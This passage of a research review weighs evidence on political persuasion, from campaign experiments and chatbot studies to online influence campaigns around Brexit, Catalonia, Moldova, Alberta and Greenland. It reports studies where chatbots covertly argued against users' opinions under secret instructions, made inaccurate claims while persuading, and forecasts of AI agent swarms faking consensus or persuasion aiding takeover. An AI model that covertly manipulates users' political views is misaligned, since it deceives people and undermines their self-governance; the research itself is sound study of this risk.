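American election campaigns provided most of the early evidence. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact and advertising changed how people voted, and found an average effect of zero in general elections. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact, and the average was again zero.

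One exception was contact months before an election, which changed some minds, though Mother Jones reports that the effect wore off by Election Day. Campaigns could also do better against a candidate with unusually unpopular positions if they spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how Working America, a canvassing group linked to trade unions, ran early experiments to learn which voters responded. In one state, choosing voters this way gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls and intuition.

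In Russia, a field experiment found that an anti-government message worked better than a pro-government one. Shortly before the presidential election of March 2018, the television presenter Vladimir Solovyov released an online documentary in which Putin talked about world politics, including the annexation of Crimea. Rochlitz, Schoors and Zakharov (2023), in *Can Authoritarian Propaganda Compete with the Opposition on Social Media?*, had pollsters telephone 1,533 people in six provincial cities. The pollsters told a randomly chosen third about Solovyov's film and another third about a film by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on the wealth of the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, and texted both groups a link. The remaining third were told about neither film.

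After the election, 862 people answered a second call. Hearing about Navalny's film reduced the share who said they had voted for Putin by 9 percentage points, while hearing about Solovyov's film made no difference overall. These figures cover everyone who heard about a film, whether or not they watched it. The description of Navalny's film mentioned corruption and mass protests, so the description alone may have affected people.

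The average effect of Solovyov's film hides opposite effects on two groups. Putin gained votes among the 212 people who got their news only from traditional media such as television, by 12 percent in one passage of the paper and 15 percent in another. He lost votes among internet news users who were unhappy with the government. These groups are small, and the votes are self-reported. People who have just heard a pollster promote Navalny's film may also feel freer to admit voting against Putin.

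An experiment in Taiwan dealt with an issue closer to a sovereignty dispute. The *China Times* belongs to a Taiwanese billionaire with large businesses in China, who said he bought it to promote views friendly to Beijing. In *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, Kao (2026) gave volunteers incentives to read the paper's political news in the two weeks before the January 2020 presidential election, while a comparison group read its entertainment news. Of those who had not planned to vote for Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing preferred, 15.9 percent shifted towards him. The effect came mainly from independents and voters already friendly to China. Sceptics' attitudes to China, if anything, got worse.

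Kao's result, expressed as a persuasion rate, is about four times the figure for Serbian radio in Croatia, but his volunteers had incentives and daily reminders to keep reading. If one voter in ten had chosen to read the newspaper as steadily, Han would have gained about one percentage point, and he lost by more than 18. Voting for Han was also not the same as voting for unification.

### Chatbots in paid conversations

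Researchers have since tested large language models such as ChatGPT, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies in conversation. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat for several minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

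A point on this scale is different from a percentage point of the vote. If everyone in a group moved from 30 to 40, the effect would be ten points but nobody would have crossed the midpoint. If they had all started at 45, the same effect would have moved everyone across it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average compared with the control group. The most persuasive combinations of model and instructions moved them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

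Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the models' 466,769 checkable claims as accurate. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, and almost 30 percent of claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate. False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase its effect.

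Hause Lin and colleagues measured support for candidates instead of policies in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published on the same day. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot randomly assigned to promote either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The experiment compared people who heard opposite cases. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI. That was about four times the average effect of advertisements in the previous two elections. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, Brewminate reports.

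The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, at around ten points among opposition voters. One likely reason is that most Americans had held firm opinions about Trump for years. In all three countries, chatbots promoting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. As in the British experiments, accuracy had little to do with persuasion. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) quotes Lin and colleagues' conclusion that there were "no substantial persuasive gains associated with attempting to mislead". But David Rand, who co-wrote both papers, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

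#### Replications and extensions in 2026

Several experiments have since confirmed that chatbots are persuasive in this setting. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le tested seven leading models and found that the models changed Americans' attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders. British participants discussed one of ten policies without being told whether their partner was a person. Members of the public shifted their views by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, champion debaters by 8.3 and AI by almost 14. After spending eight hours studying the AI, the debaters still reached only 9.7. The AI's advantage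 disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, which reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The canvassers moved paid participants by about seven points, whereas campaign contact in American general elections has had an average effect of zero. Views on British policy are probably easier to shift than American votes, which would explain some of the gap. But some of it probably comes from the paid setting, which also helped the chatbots.

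Changing a border also requires people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on issues such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

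The chatbots that changed the most opinions were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Factual arguments were among the best at changing opinions but gained the fewest signatures of eight approaches. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The researchers compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one study and eight in the other, so they could have missed a weak link between opinion and action. Still, the result suggests that an independence movement might gain more by using chatbots to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents. Signing a petition takes a minute and risks very little, so these results are weaker evidence about strikes or armed revolt.

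Believing that a chatbot is foreign may not make it less persuasive. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate the same OpenAI model, which they believed was either American or Chinese. People trusted the "Chinese" chatbot less at first, but it changed their attitudes just as much. People with a defensive pride in their own nation changed their minds less, whichever label they saw. The topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, so the chatbot had no obvious national interest in the answer. A Chinese chatbot arguing that Taiwan belongs to China might meet more resistance.

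No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot can change people's views on independence, a border or their own nationality.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained a month after British participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the American, Canadian and Polish research, about a third remained after more than a month. These are substantial shares for a conversation of less than ten minutes.

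In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues returned to their comparison of AI with human persuaders and questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI had also raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, but when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect.

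About 14 percent of the effect remained after ten months. If an effect shrank to 40 percent of its size every month, only about a ten-thousandth would remain by then. The 14 and 40 percent figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the effect can last. The remaining effect also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

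### A chatbot that raises the subject itself

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot in more ordinary use. They built one with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions. Whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening, it was to argue in passing against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

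The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions differ). Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. In an imaginary ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by one. The one-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

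After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. Dividing the effect by the difference in exposure, as Kern and Hainmueller did for West German television, gives an effect of 0.068 on people who received the argument, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to make the argument received it more than twice as often, but their opinions changed no more. The passing remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

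Users rated the altered chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it measurably less during the study.

This experiment is the best evidence so far on AI persuasion outside a survey, but it does not set an upper limit on the effect. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and did not train it to persuade. A company that pushed harder might have more effect, at a greater risk of being caught. In other respects, the experiment made persuasion easier than usual, because the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

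### From a paid conversation to a population

To estimate what such conversations could do to a whole electorate, we need to know how many voters would have one and how much of the effect would survive until the vote. Let r be the share of voters who have the conversation, e the change in support among them, and k the share of that change left on voting day. The shift in the whole electorate is then roughly

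r × e × k

If 40 percent of the 21-point effect from the open conversation about basic income remained a month later, the vote would shift by 8.4 points if every voter took part and by 0.4 points if one in twenty did. A 0.4-point shift would have left Quebec's sovereigntists just short of a majority in 1995.

The formula assumes that people who choose to talk about politics with a chatbot respond like those who are paid to. The volunteers may be harder to persuade, because they are probably the most politically engaged and have the firmest opinions. Participants in the 2025 British experiments exchanged seven rounds of messages on average when their pay required only two, which is some evidence that people would talk willingly, although these participants had already signed up for a survey.

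The formula also omits persuasion by the other side. The American results imply that if every Trump voter had talked to a pro-Harris chatbot and every Harris voter to a pro-Trump one, the average preference across two equally sized camps would have moved by less than one point. In an independence referendum, voters would hear from both sides through chatbots, newspapers, rallies and relatives.

An opinion given in a survey is also easier to change than a vote on which country to live in. Moving a slider from 40 to 55 has no consequences for the respondent, whereas voting for secession can put their currency, pension or passport at risk. In Scotland's independence referendum, most people who abandoned Yes late in the campaign mentioned economic or other risks. Short survey conversations held away from a campaign cannot show whether people would still be persuaded when worried about such risks.

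### What daily use of AI could change

Reach is the limit most likely to weaken as people take more of their everyday questions to chatbots. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) judged in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* that ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up than persuasion by chatbot, but they expected the risk to grow with use. In the calculation above, raising the share of voters who have the conversation from one in twenty to one in two would increase the shift from 0.4 points to 4.2.

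Political conversations are still a small share of all conversations with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026, only five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. At those rates, someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would on average have fewer than one about an election and four or five about politics more broadly. A referendum on independence might come up much more often, because it can dominate public life for two years, as Scotland's did.

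People would then be asking for the information themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their region could afford independence invites a long, factual answer, the kind that changed opinions most in the paid experiments. The effect of a slanted answer might be closer to that of the open conversation than to that of the passing remarks about basic income.

Repeated conversations could also offset decay. The weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no sign that the effect built up over time, but the arguments were brief and infrequent. Nobody has yet tested the effect of months of longer conversations.

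Whether people would still hear counter-arguments depends on who controls the chatbots. Rival campaigns with similar tools would partly cancel each other out. If a government or company slanted a chatbot that most of a population relied on, users might not get counter-arguments from it. They could still hear them elsewhere, and outsiders could detect the slant by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers over time.

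Daily use of a chatbot seems least likely to weaken people's attachment to their country, which most formed long before they used one. Researchers could test this in a place with a live dispute over independence, such as Scotland or Quebec, and question the participants again months later. Running the experiment close to a real vote would risk influencing that vote.

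## Online and AI-made campaigns observed in sovereignty disputes

The people in the chatbot experiments had agreed to a conversation, whereas a real campaign has to find its own audience. Researchers usually have good evidence of a campaign's activity (what someone posted, and sometimes who paid for it), weaker evidence of its reach (who saw it), and very little evidence of its effect (whose opinion or vote it changed). Press reports often quote a large figure for activity as if it measured effect.

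### Twitter in 2016: Brexit and the American election

Britain voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016 by 51.9 to 48.1 percent. Philip Howard and Bence Kollanyi studied the campaign on Twitter before the vote and found that less than 1 percent of the accounts in their sample sent almost a third of the messages. Many of these accounts were bots, which post automatically.

The best-known estimate of the bots' effect comes from the economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Tho Pham and Oleksandr Talavera. They estimated how many extra tweets the bots prompted real people to post, then converted those tweets into votes using the link between pro-Leave tweets and Leave votes across British regions. By their calculation, bots may have added 1.76 percentage points to Leave's share of the vote. Without those points, Leave would still have won with 50.1 percent, a margin of about a quarter of a point.

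The conversion from tweets to votes is the weak step, because a region with many Leave supporters will produce more Leave tweets and more Leave votes even if no tweet changes a mind. The economists also found that people reacted mostly to messages they already agreed with, so some of the extra tweeting was probably Leave supporters encouraging one another. The figure is better read as a rough upper limit than as a measurement.

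Claims that Russia swung the Brexit referendum have less support. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh found 419 accounts belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency that had tweeted about Brexit. The accounts sent about 3,500 such tweets, most of them after the vote. Facebook told Britain's Electoral Commission that the agency had spent 97 cents on three advertisements shown in Britain during the campaign. These figures may be low partly because the search was limited. In 2020 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the government for never having looked properly for Russian interference.

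The strongest study of the agency's effect concerns the American election that November. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, used a panel of nearly 1,500 Americans who answered surveys in April and October 2016 and let researchers see which Twitter accounts they followed. The researchers could then work out how many of the agency's posts had appeared in each person's feed and compare that number with how the person's views had changed.

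The average respondent's feed had about four posts a day from Russian accounts in the last month of the campaign, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The Russian posts went mainly to strong Republicans, most of whom were going to vote for Trump anyway. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

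Because exposure was so concentrated in 1 percent of users, only about 15 people in a panel of this size were heavily exposed. The study is good evidence that the accounts did not sway the electorate as a whole, but it provides little evidence about how heavy exposure affects an individual. It also covers only Twitter, not the agency's Facebook pages or the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked.

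### Catalonia, 2017

On 1 October 2017 the government of Catalonia held a referendum on independence that Spain's Constitutional Court had suspended. About 90 percent of voters chose Yes on a turnout of about 43 percent, because most opponents stayed away. Spanish police used force to stop people voting, and videos of the violence spread around the world.

The newspaper *El País* reported that Russian networks were amplifying the crisis in Catalonia. Javier Lesaca, a researcher at George Washington University, found that accounts linked to Venezuela and apparently automated accounts had spread many of the stories about Catalonia from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. In November two Spanish ministers said that much of the activity had come from Russian and Venezuelan territory, but they did not blame the Russian government. Massimo Stella, Emilio Ferrara and Manlio De Domenico studied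 nearly four million tweets and found that bots targeted influential people on both sides and sent supporters of independence a lot of violent and inflammatory material.

All of this shows that campaigns took place, but the votes give little sign that they changed many minds. Parties favouring independence won 47.8 percent in the Catalan election of September 2015 and 47.5 percent in that of December 2017, when opponents also turned out in large numbers. Foreign accounts might have kept support from falling after the crisis, but so might anger at the police. The independence movement had been strong for years before RT took an interest in it.

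The outcome did not depend on the level of support either. When the Catalan parliament declared independence on 27 October, Madrid dismissed the Catalan government and no state recognised the new republic.

### AI in the elections of 2024

All of these campaigns came before generative AI could produce fluent text and realistic images and voices on request. Many people expected it to disrupt the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that its effect had been much smaller than predicted, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more.

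Their explanation is mainly that voters are hard to persuade by any means. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, but it does not make people pay attention to them. In one experiment they cite, Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no detectable difference in how people saw the candidates or whether they voted.

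Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) from elections in 2024 and judged that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Campaigns used some of these openly, for example to translate a candidate's speech. Kapoor and Narayanan thought an ordinary misleading edit would have worked as well as most of the deceptive ones.

Simon and Altay wrote before the large chatbot experiments of December 2025, in which conversations were far more persuasive than advertisements. Their argument is therefore stronger for mass-produced content than for chatbots that people consult. They also limited their argument to broadly democratic countries. A small average effect can still decide a very close vote.

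### Moldova: a margin of 10,600 votes

Moldova, a former Soviet republic between Romania and Ukraine, held a referendum on 20 October 2024 on whether to write membership of the European Union into its constitution as a national goal. Yes won by 50.35 to 49.65 percent, a margin of about 10,600 votes out of 1.49 million. Most voters inside the country voted No, but about three quarters of Moldovans voting abroad voted Yes, which was enough to change the result.

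Ilan Shor, a businessman convicted in Moldova over the theft of about a billion dollars from the country's banks, ran much of the No campaign from Moscow. He publicly offered money to people who joined his campaign. The police said his network sent about $39 million to more than 130,000 people in September and October. Fake videos of President Maia Sandu, some made with AI, also circulated online. Russia denied interfering.

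The effect of the payments depends on what the recipients would have done without them. Suppose 130,000 people took the money and all voted No. If they would all have voted No anyway, the payments changed nothing. Without the payments, Yes would have won about 55 percent if they had all stayed at home, and about 59 percent if they had all voted Yes. Some recipients presumably took the money and then voted as they liked, or not at all, which would make the effect smaller. Most polls had shown Yes comfortably ahead, so the payments may well have lowered its share by several points, but the polls may also have been wrong.

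The separate effect of the online material is even harder to determine. Shor's network paid people, organised protests and spread messages in the same places at the same time, so no group saw the videos without also being offered money, or the reverse. Many voters were also hostile to the EU beforehand. In Gagauzia, a mostly Russian-speaking region where Shor's allies held power, about 95 percent voted No, but about 97 percent had opposed closer ties with the EU in an unofficial referendum in February 2014, long before Shor's payments or any AI video.

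#### The election of 2025

A few days before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, the BBC reported that an undercover journalist had joined a secret network that promised people about $170 a month for posting pro-Russian propaganda. The organisers told recruits to use ChatGPT to write their posts. The BBC linked the network to at least 90 TikTok accounts, whose videos had received more than 23 million views since January. Moldova has about 2.4 million people.

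TikTok's public view counts do not show how many people watched, who they were or where they live. Sandu's pro-EU party won 50.2 percent of the vote, down from 52.8 percent in 2021, and kept its majority. The main pro-Russian alliance won about 24 percent.

The campaign may have failed, or it might have succeeded if the authorities had not raided Shor's network, blocked websites and barred two parties from the ballot shortly before the vote. It may also have cost Sandu's party a few points, but governments often lose votes after four years in office, and this one had presided over an energy crisis. Cash, paid posts, police raids and energy prices all affected the same voters in the same months, so their effects are hard to separate.

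### Alberta, 2026

The western Canadian province of Alberta held a referendum on 19 October 2026 on whether to stay in Canada. It was the first vote on leaving a country held when voters could routinely ask a chatbot for advice. Premier Danielle Smith, who opposed separation, called the vote under pressure from separatists in her own party. Voters chose between remaining a province of Canada and having the provincial government begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation.

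Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) at McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy followed the debate on five platforms. In *Alberta’s Referendum, Online*, they found that 114 accounts had received about half of all engagement, such as likes and shares, since January 2025. Of these, 66 argued for independence and 29 for staying. The pro-independence accounts received about 80 percent of the group's engagement and the pro-staying accounts about 10 percent, while polls had about two thirds of Albertans voting to stay.

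#### What AI contributed

Campaigners used AI openly. The share of AI-generated images in pro-independence posts on X grew 3.5-fold from January 2025, and in some Facebook groups nearly a third of all shared images were AI-generated. Carleton University describes AI-generated anthems for an independent Alberta, including one with the separation question in its lyrics, followed by a chorus of "Yeah!"

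The largest known covert effort was commercial. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) identified 20 YouTube channels that posed as Albertan and promoted both secession and annexation by the United States. AI avatars and paid American voice actors read the scripts, often mispronouncing local names. The channels had nearly 40 million views. In April the researchers could not tell who ran them or why, but others later traced them to a Dutch-based operation that made videos for advertising revenue, and YouTube removed them. The network was foreign and deceptive, but it does not seem to have been an influence operation, because no state is known to have run or commissioned it.

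The 40 million views equal about 13 for each registered voter in Alberta, but many must have come from elsewhere, since people in the rest of Canada and the United States also follow the subject.

Chatbots reached people who were looking for information. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, which puts an AI-written summary above search results, about the consequences of Alberta's separation, and the answers were unpredictable or conflicting about half the time. Aengus Bridgman, one of the researchers, told the Canadian Press that even the answer on whether taxes would be higher in an independent Alberta could change (*Experts eye Alberta referendum as case study on impacts of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Inconsistent answers are bad for voters, but they are unlikely to favour one side, because some users will be told that taxes would rise and others that they would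 not.

#### Russian and American amplification

Foreign actors were involved, but researchers described the scale of their involvement very differently. In a report for the monitoring group DisinfoWatch, Kolga, Phillips and colleagues counted 67 articles about Alberta or the "51st state" in four months on the Canadian section of the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Kremlin-friendly material. They counted 14 about Ontario, which has about three times as many people. They also cited research that attributes the website "Alberta Separatist" to a covert Russian operation, Storm-1516, though the site's audience seems to have been small.

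American involvement was mostly public. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called Alberta "a natural partner", and separatist leaders said that senior American officials had met them at least three times. In a video with about 171,000 views on X, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, argued that the United States should recognise an independent Alberta. But Kolga and colleagues stress that foreigners did not create the separatist movement, which grew out of long-standing grievances over energy policy and taxes.

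Research covered in *Russian-linked actors stoking division in Alberta separation debate, research says* (Kanygin, 2026) found that the debate had become a prime target for foreign influence online by August. Smith acknowledged on 18 August that foreign influence was targeting the referendum (Case, 2026, *What Happens to Democratic Decision-Making in a Fragmented Information Environment?*). But the McGill researchers reported in September that they had found no evidence of a covert, coordinated or disproportionate campaign by Russia or the United States, although open American engagement had risen sharply in late August during a trade war between Canada and the United States.

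These findings are compatible. In October, University of Regina researchers attributed about three quarters of suspected foreign activity to Russian sources and the rest to American ones, but these are shares of the foreign activity, not of the whole debate. Sixty-seven articles in four months is roughly one every two days. *Statement from Commissioner Boegman regarding influence activities in the Alberta referendum* (2026), from the Office of the Foreign Influence Commissioner of Canada, acknowledged concerns and reminded people working for foreign principals to register, but made no finding.

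#### The polls and the count

Six polling firms asked about the ballot options more than once between May, when Smith announced the question, and the vote.

| Firm | Binding vote on leaving, first poll | Last poll | Remain, first poll | Last poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angus Reid | 35% (May) | 34% (October) | 60% | 66% |
| Leger | 24% (May–June) | 21% (October) | 68% | 74% |
| Ipsos | 19% (May–June) | 23% (October) | 72% | 70% |
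| Pollara | 23% (June–July) | 23% (October) | 70% | 73% |
| Abacus Data | 24% (September) | 24% (October) | 64% | 68% |
| Research Co. | 22% (August) | 22% (October) | 74% | 74% |

The firms disagreed about the level of support for a binding vote, but none found a trend larger than its margin of error, and the average change across the six firms was zero. Undecided voters mostly moved to Remain. In the spring, Kolga and colleagues had warned that support for separation, then at 27 percent, was in a range where sudden swings had begun before, as in Scotland and Quebec, but no such swing followed.

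In the final count, 1,556,316 people (74.9 percent) voted to remain and 520,233 (25.1 percent) voted for a binding referendum on separation (Lavallee-Koenig, *Alberta referendum official results*, 2026). Turnout was 70.4 percent (Elections Alberta, *Referendum Official Results*, 2026), the highest for a provincewide vote since at least 1975 (Farrell, *Final numbers in*, 2026). The referendum option won a majority in only two of the province's 87 ridings, both rural, and by less than two points in each. The next day Smith promised not to hold another referendum on separation while she was premier (CTV News, *‘I will honour this mandate’*, 2026).

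#### What the result can and cannot settle

The separatists dominated the online debate by eight to one but lost the vote by three to one, so likes and shares were a very poor guide to public opinion. To win, they would have needed to convert a third of the people who voted to remain. In Quebec in 1995, converting one in 87 would have been enough.

We cannot conclude from the vote that the online campaign had no effect, because something else may have offset it. Trump's trade war and his talk of making Canada the 51st state helped Prime Minister Mark Carney rally support in Alberta, according to ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026).

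The campaign may also have shifted opinion before the polling began. Former premier Jason Kenney told reporters that separatist parties had traditionally won only 1 or 2 percent of the vote, but that is a poor baseline because people who favour separation often vote for larger parties. Kenney also told CTV News that only 6 to 8 percent of Albertans truly wanted an independent state and that the others had wanted to send a message. If he is right, much of the 25 percent was a protest vote, and the wording of the second option made such a vote fairly safe.

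The movement's most plausible achievement is that the vote took place. Separatists needed roughly 178,000 valid signatures for a referendum and collected almost 223,000. A judge struck the petition down in May because the organisers had not consulted Indigenous peoples, and eight days later Smith put a softer question on the ballot. Online organising probably helped gather the signatures, although volunteers still had to collect them in person. A rival petition for staying in Canada gathered over 400,000 signatures.

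Researchers could learn more by applying Eady and colleagues' method to a few thousand Albertans, matching their social media feeds with their survey answers before and after the campaign. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The terrain method is not available because terrain doesn't determine which places can receive YouTube.

### Greenland, 2025–26

Greenland, a self-governing territory of the Kingdom of Denmark, has about 57,000 inhabitants. Trump had wanted the United States to acquire it since his first term, and in January 2025 he refused to rule out using force.

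That August the Danish broadcaster DR reported that at least three Americans with ties to Trump had been running covert influence operations in Greenland. According to DR's sources, one of them had listed Greenlanders friendly to the United States and looked for stories that would make Denmark look bad. Denmark summoned the senior American diplomat in Copenhagen. *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns* (Swed and Giemza) describes the alleged aim as promoting secession. The reported methods relied more on personal meetings than on mass messaging or AI, and a few people with good contacts could matter in such a small population.

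Opinion polls suggest that such a campaign would have found far more support for independence than for joining the United States. In a Verian poll from January 2025, 56 percent of Greenlanders said they would vote for independence from Denmark, though many would change their minds if independence lowered their standard of living. Only 6 percent wanted to leave the Danish realm and join the United States, and 85 percent did not. To win a majority for joining, an American campaign would have had to persuade nearly half of the other 94 percent.

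Trump's threats seem to have made persuasion harder. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, then withdrew the threat after ruling out force in a speech at Davos. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, said that month that Greenlanders would choose Denmark over the United States if they had to choose. His party favours eventual independence, so American pressure had moved him closer to Denmark, at least in public.

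Governments settled the Greenland dispute by negotiation, announcing a defence agreement on 18 September 2026. Trump said it gave the United States "permanent control" of Greenland. Denmark replied that it "does not and cannot transfer sovereignty", and Greenland's government said it had agreed only to defence cooperation (Mehdi 2026, written before the text was public). The agreement updates one from 1951 that already gave American forces rights on the island without affecting Danish sovereignty, which the new text reaffirms.

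Trump and the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers displayed the signed agreement in New York on 22 September, and the Danish parliament approved it by 109 votes to 0 in late November. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *Danish parliament unanimously approves expanded US military presence in Greenland* (2026), which opposes the deal, its main terms allow the United States to expand its existing base at Pituffik and set up military posts at two more locations. They also limit investment in key industries such as mining to investors from NATO members, EU members and NATO partners.

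The United States therefore gained military access and some economic influence, but the border did not change. Danish and Greenlandic leaders conceded this after twenty months of threats, and nothing suggests that a change in Greenlandic opinion caused the concessions. By claiming "permanent control", Trump told his supporters at home that he had won the island, though Denmark still holds it.

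## What the record implies for claims about AI persuasion

The best-known warnings about AI persuasion concern elections and democracy rather than borders. They also vary considerably in strength, so it helps to know who has claimed what before applying them to territory.

### Warnings and forecasts

In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues described malicious "swarms" of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision. The agents would keep stable identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adjust to people's reactions and work across several social media platforms. The researchers expect that swarms could fake public agreement and, over long periods, alter a community's language, symbols and identity. Of these effects, a change of identity is the closest to a change in national allegiance. They call the harms "conditional claims" that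 depend partly on how platforms reward coordinated posting, and they do not estimate how many people's minds a swarm would change.

AI developers treat persuasion as a possible danger but have not settled how to measure it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its process for tracking severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for risks to prepare for in advance: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI did not explain which of these persuasion failed. It said it would rely on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

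OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework counts influence operations and election interference as harmful manipulation. It defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological ones, and for loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

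Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2026) studies this with randomised experiments on how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. Google argues against very costly security for such models, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning fits elections better than secession, because voters can replace a government after a few years but can rarely reverse a change of border.

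The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, concluded that AI could influence people in experiments at least as well as non-experts could. It found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or especially effective outside experiments. It also cited an estimate that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds about 1.8 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling a nine-point effect would take 100,000 times as much computing power. However, developers have other options that need less computing power, such as training a model on whether its users changed their minds.

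The boldest forecast is in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch 2026), an article for the research group Forethought. Linch thinks that AI manipulation is within the human range today, is reasonably likely to go well beyond the best human persuaders in the near future, and could be central to an AI takeover. The historical record is a weak guide to superhuman persuasion, since no campaign in it had persuaders above human level.

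### What the sceptics argue

Simon and Altay were already sceptical about AI persuasion before the 2024 elections. They argue that their explanations for AI's small effect that year are also reasons to doubt forecasts that it will upend later elections. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon's precedent is Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that many people credited with helping to swing the Brexit referendum and Trump's election in 2016. Later research largely debunked the claims about its personalised advertising. Simon expects people to discount chatbots they distrust, as they do politicians and newspapers they dislike. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations will wear down trust in all of them.

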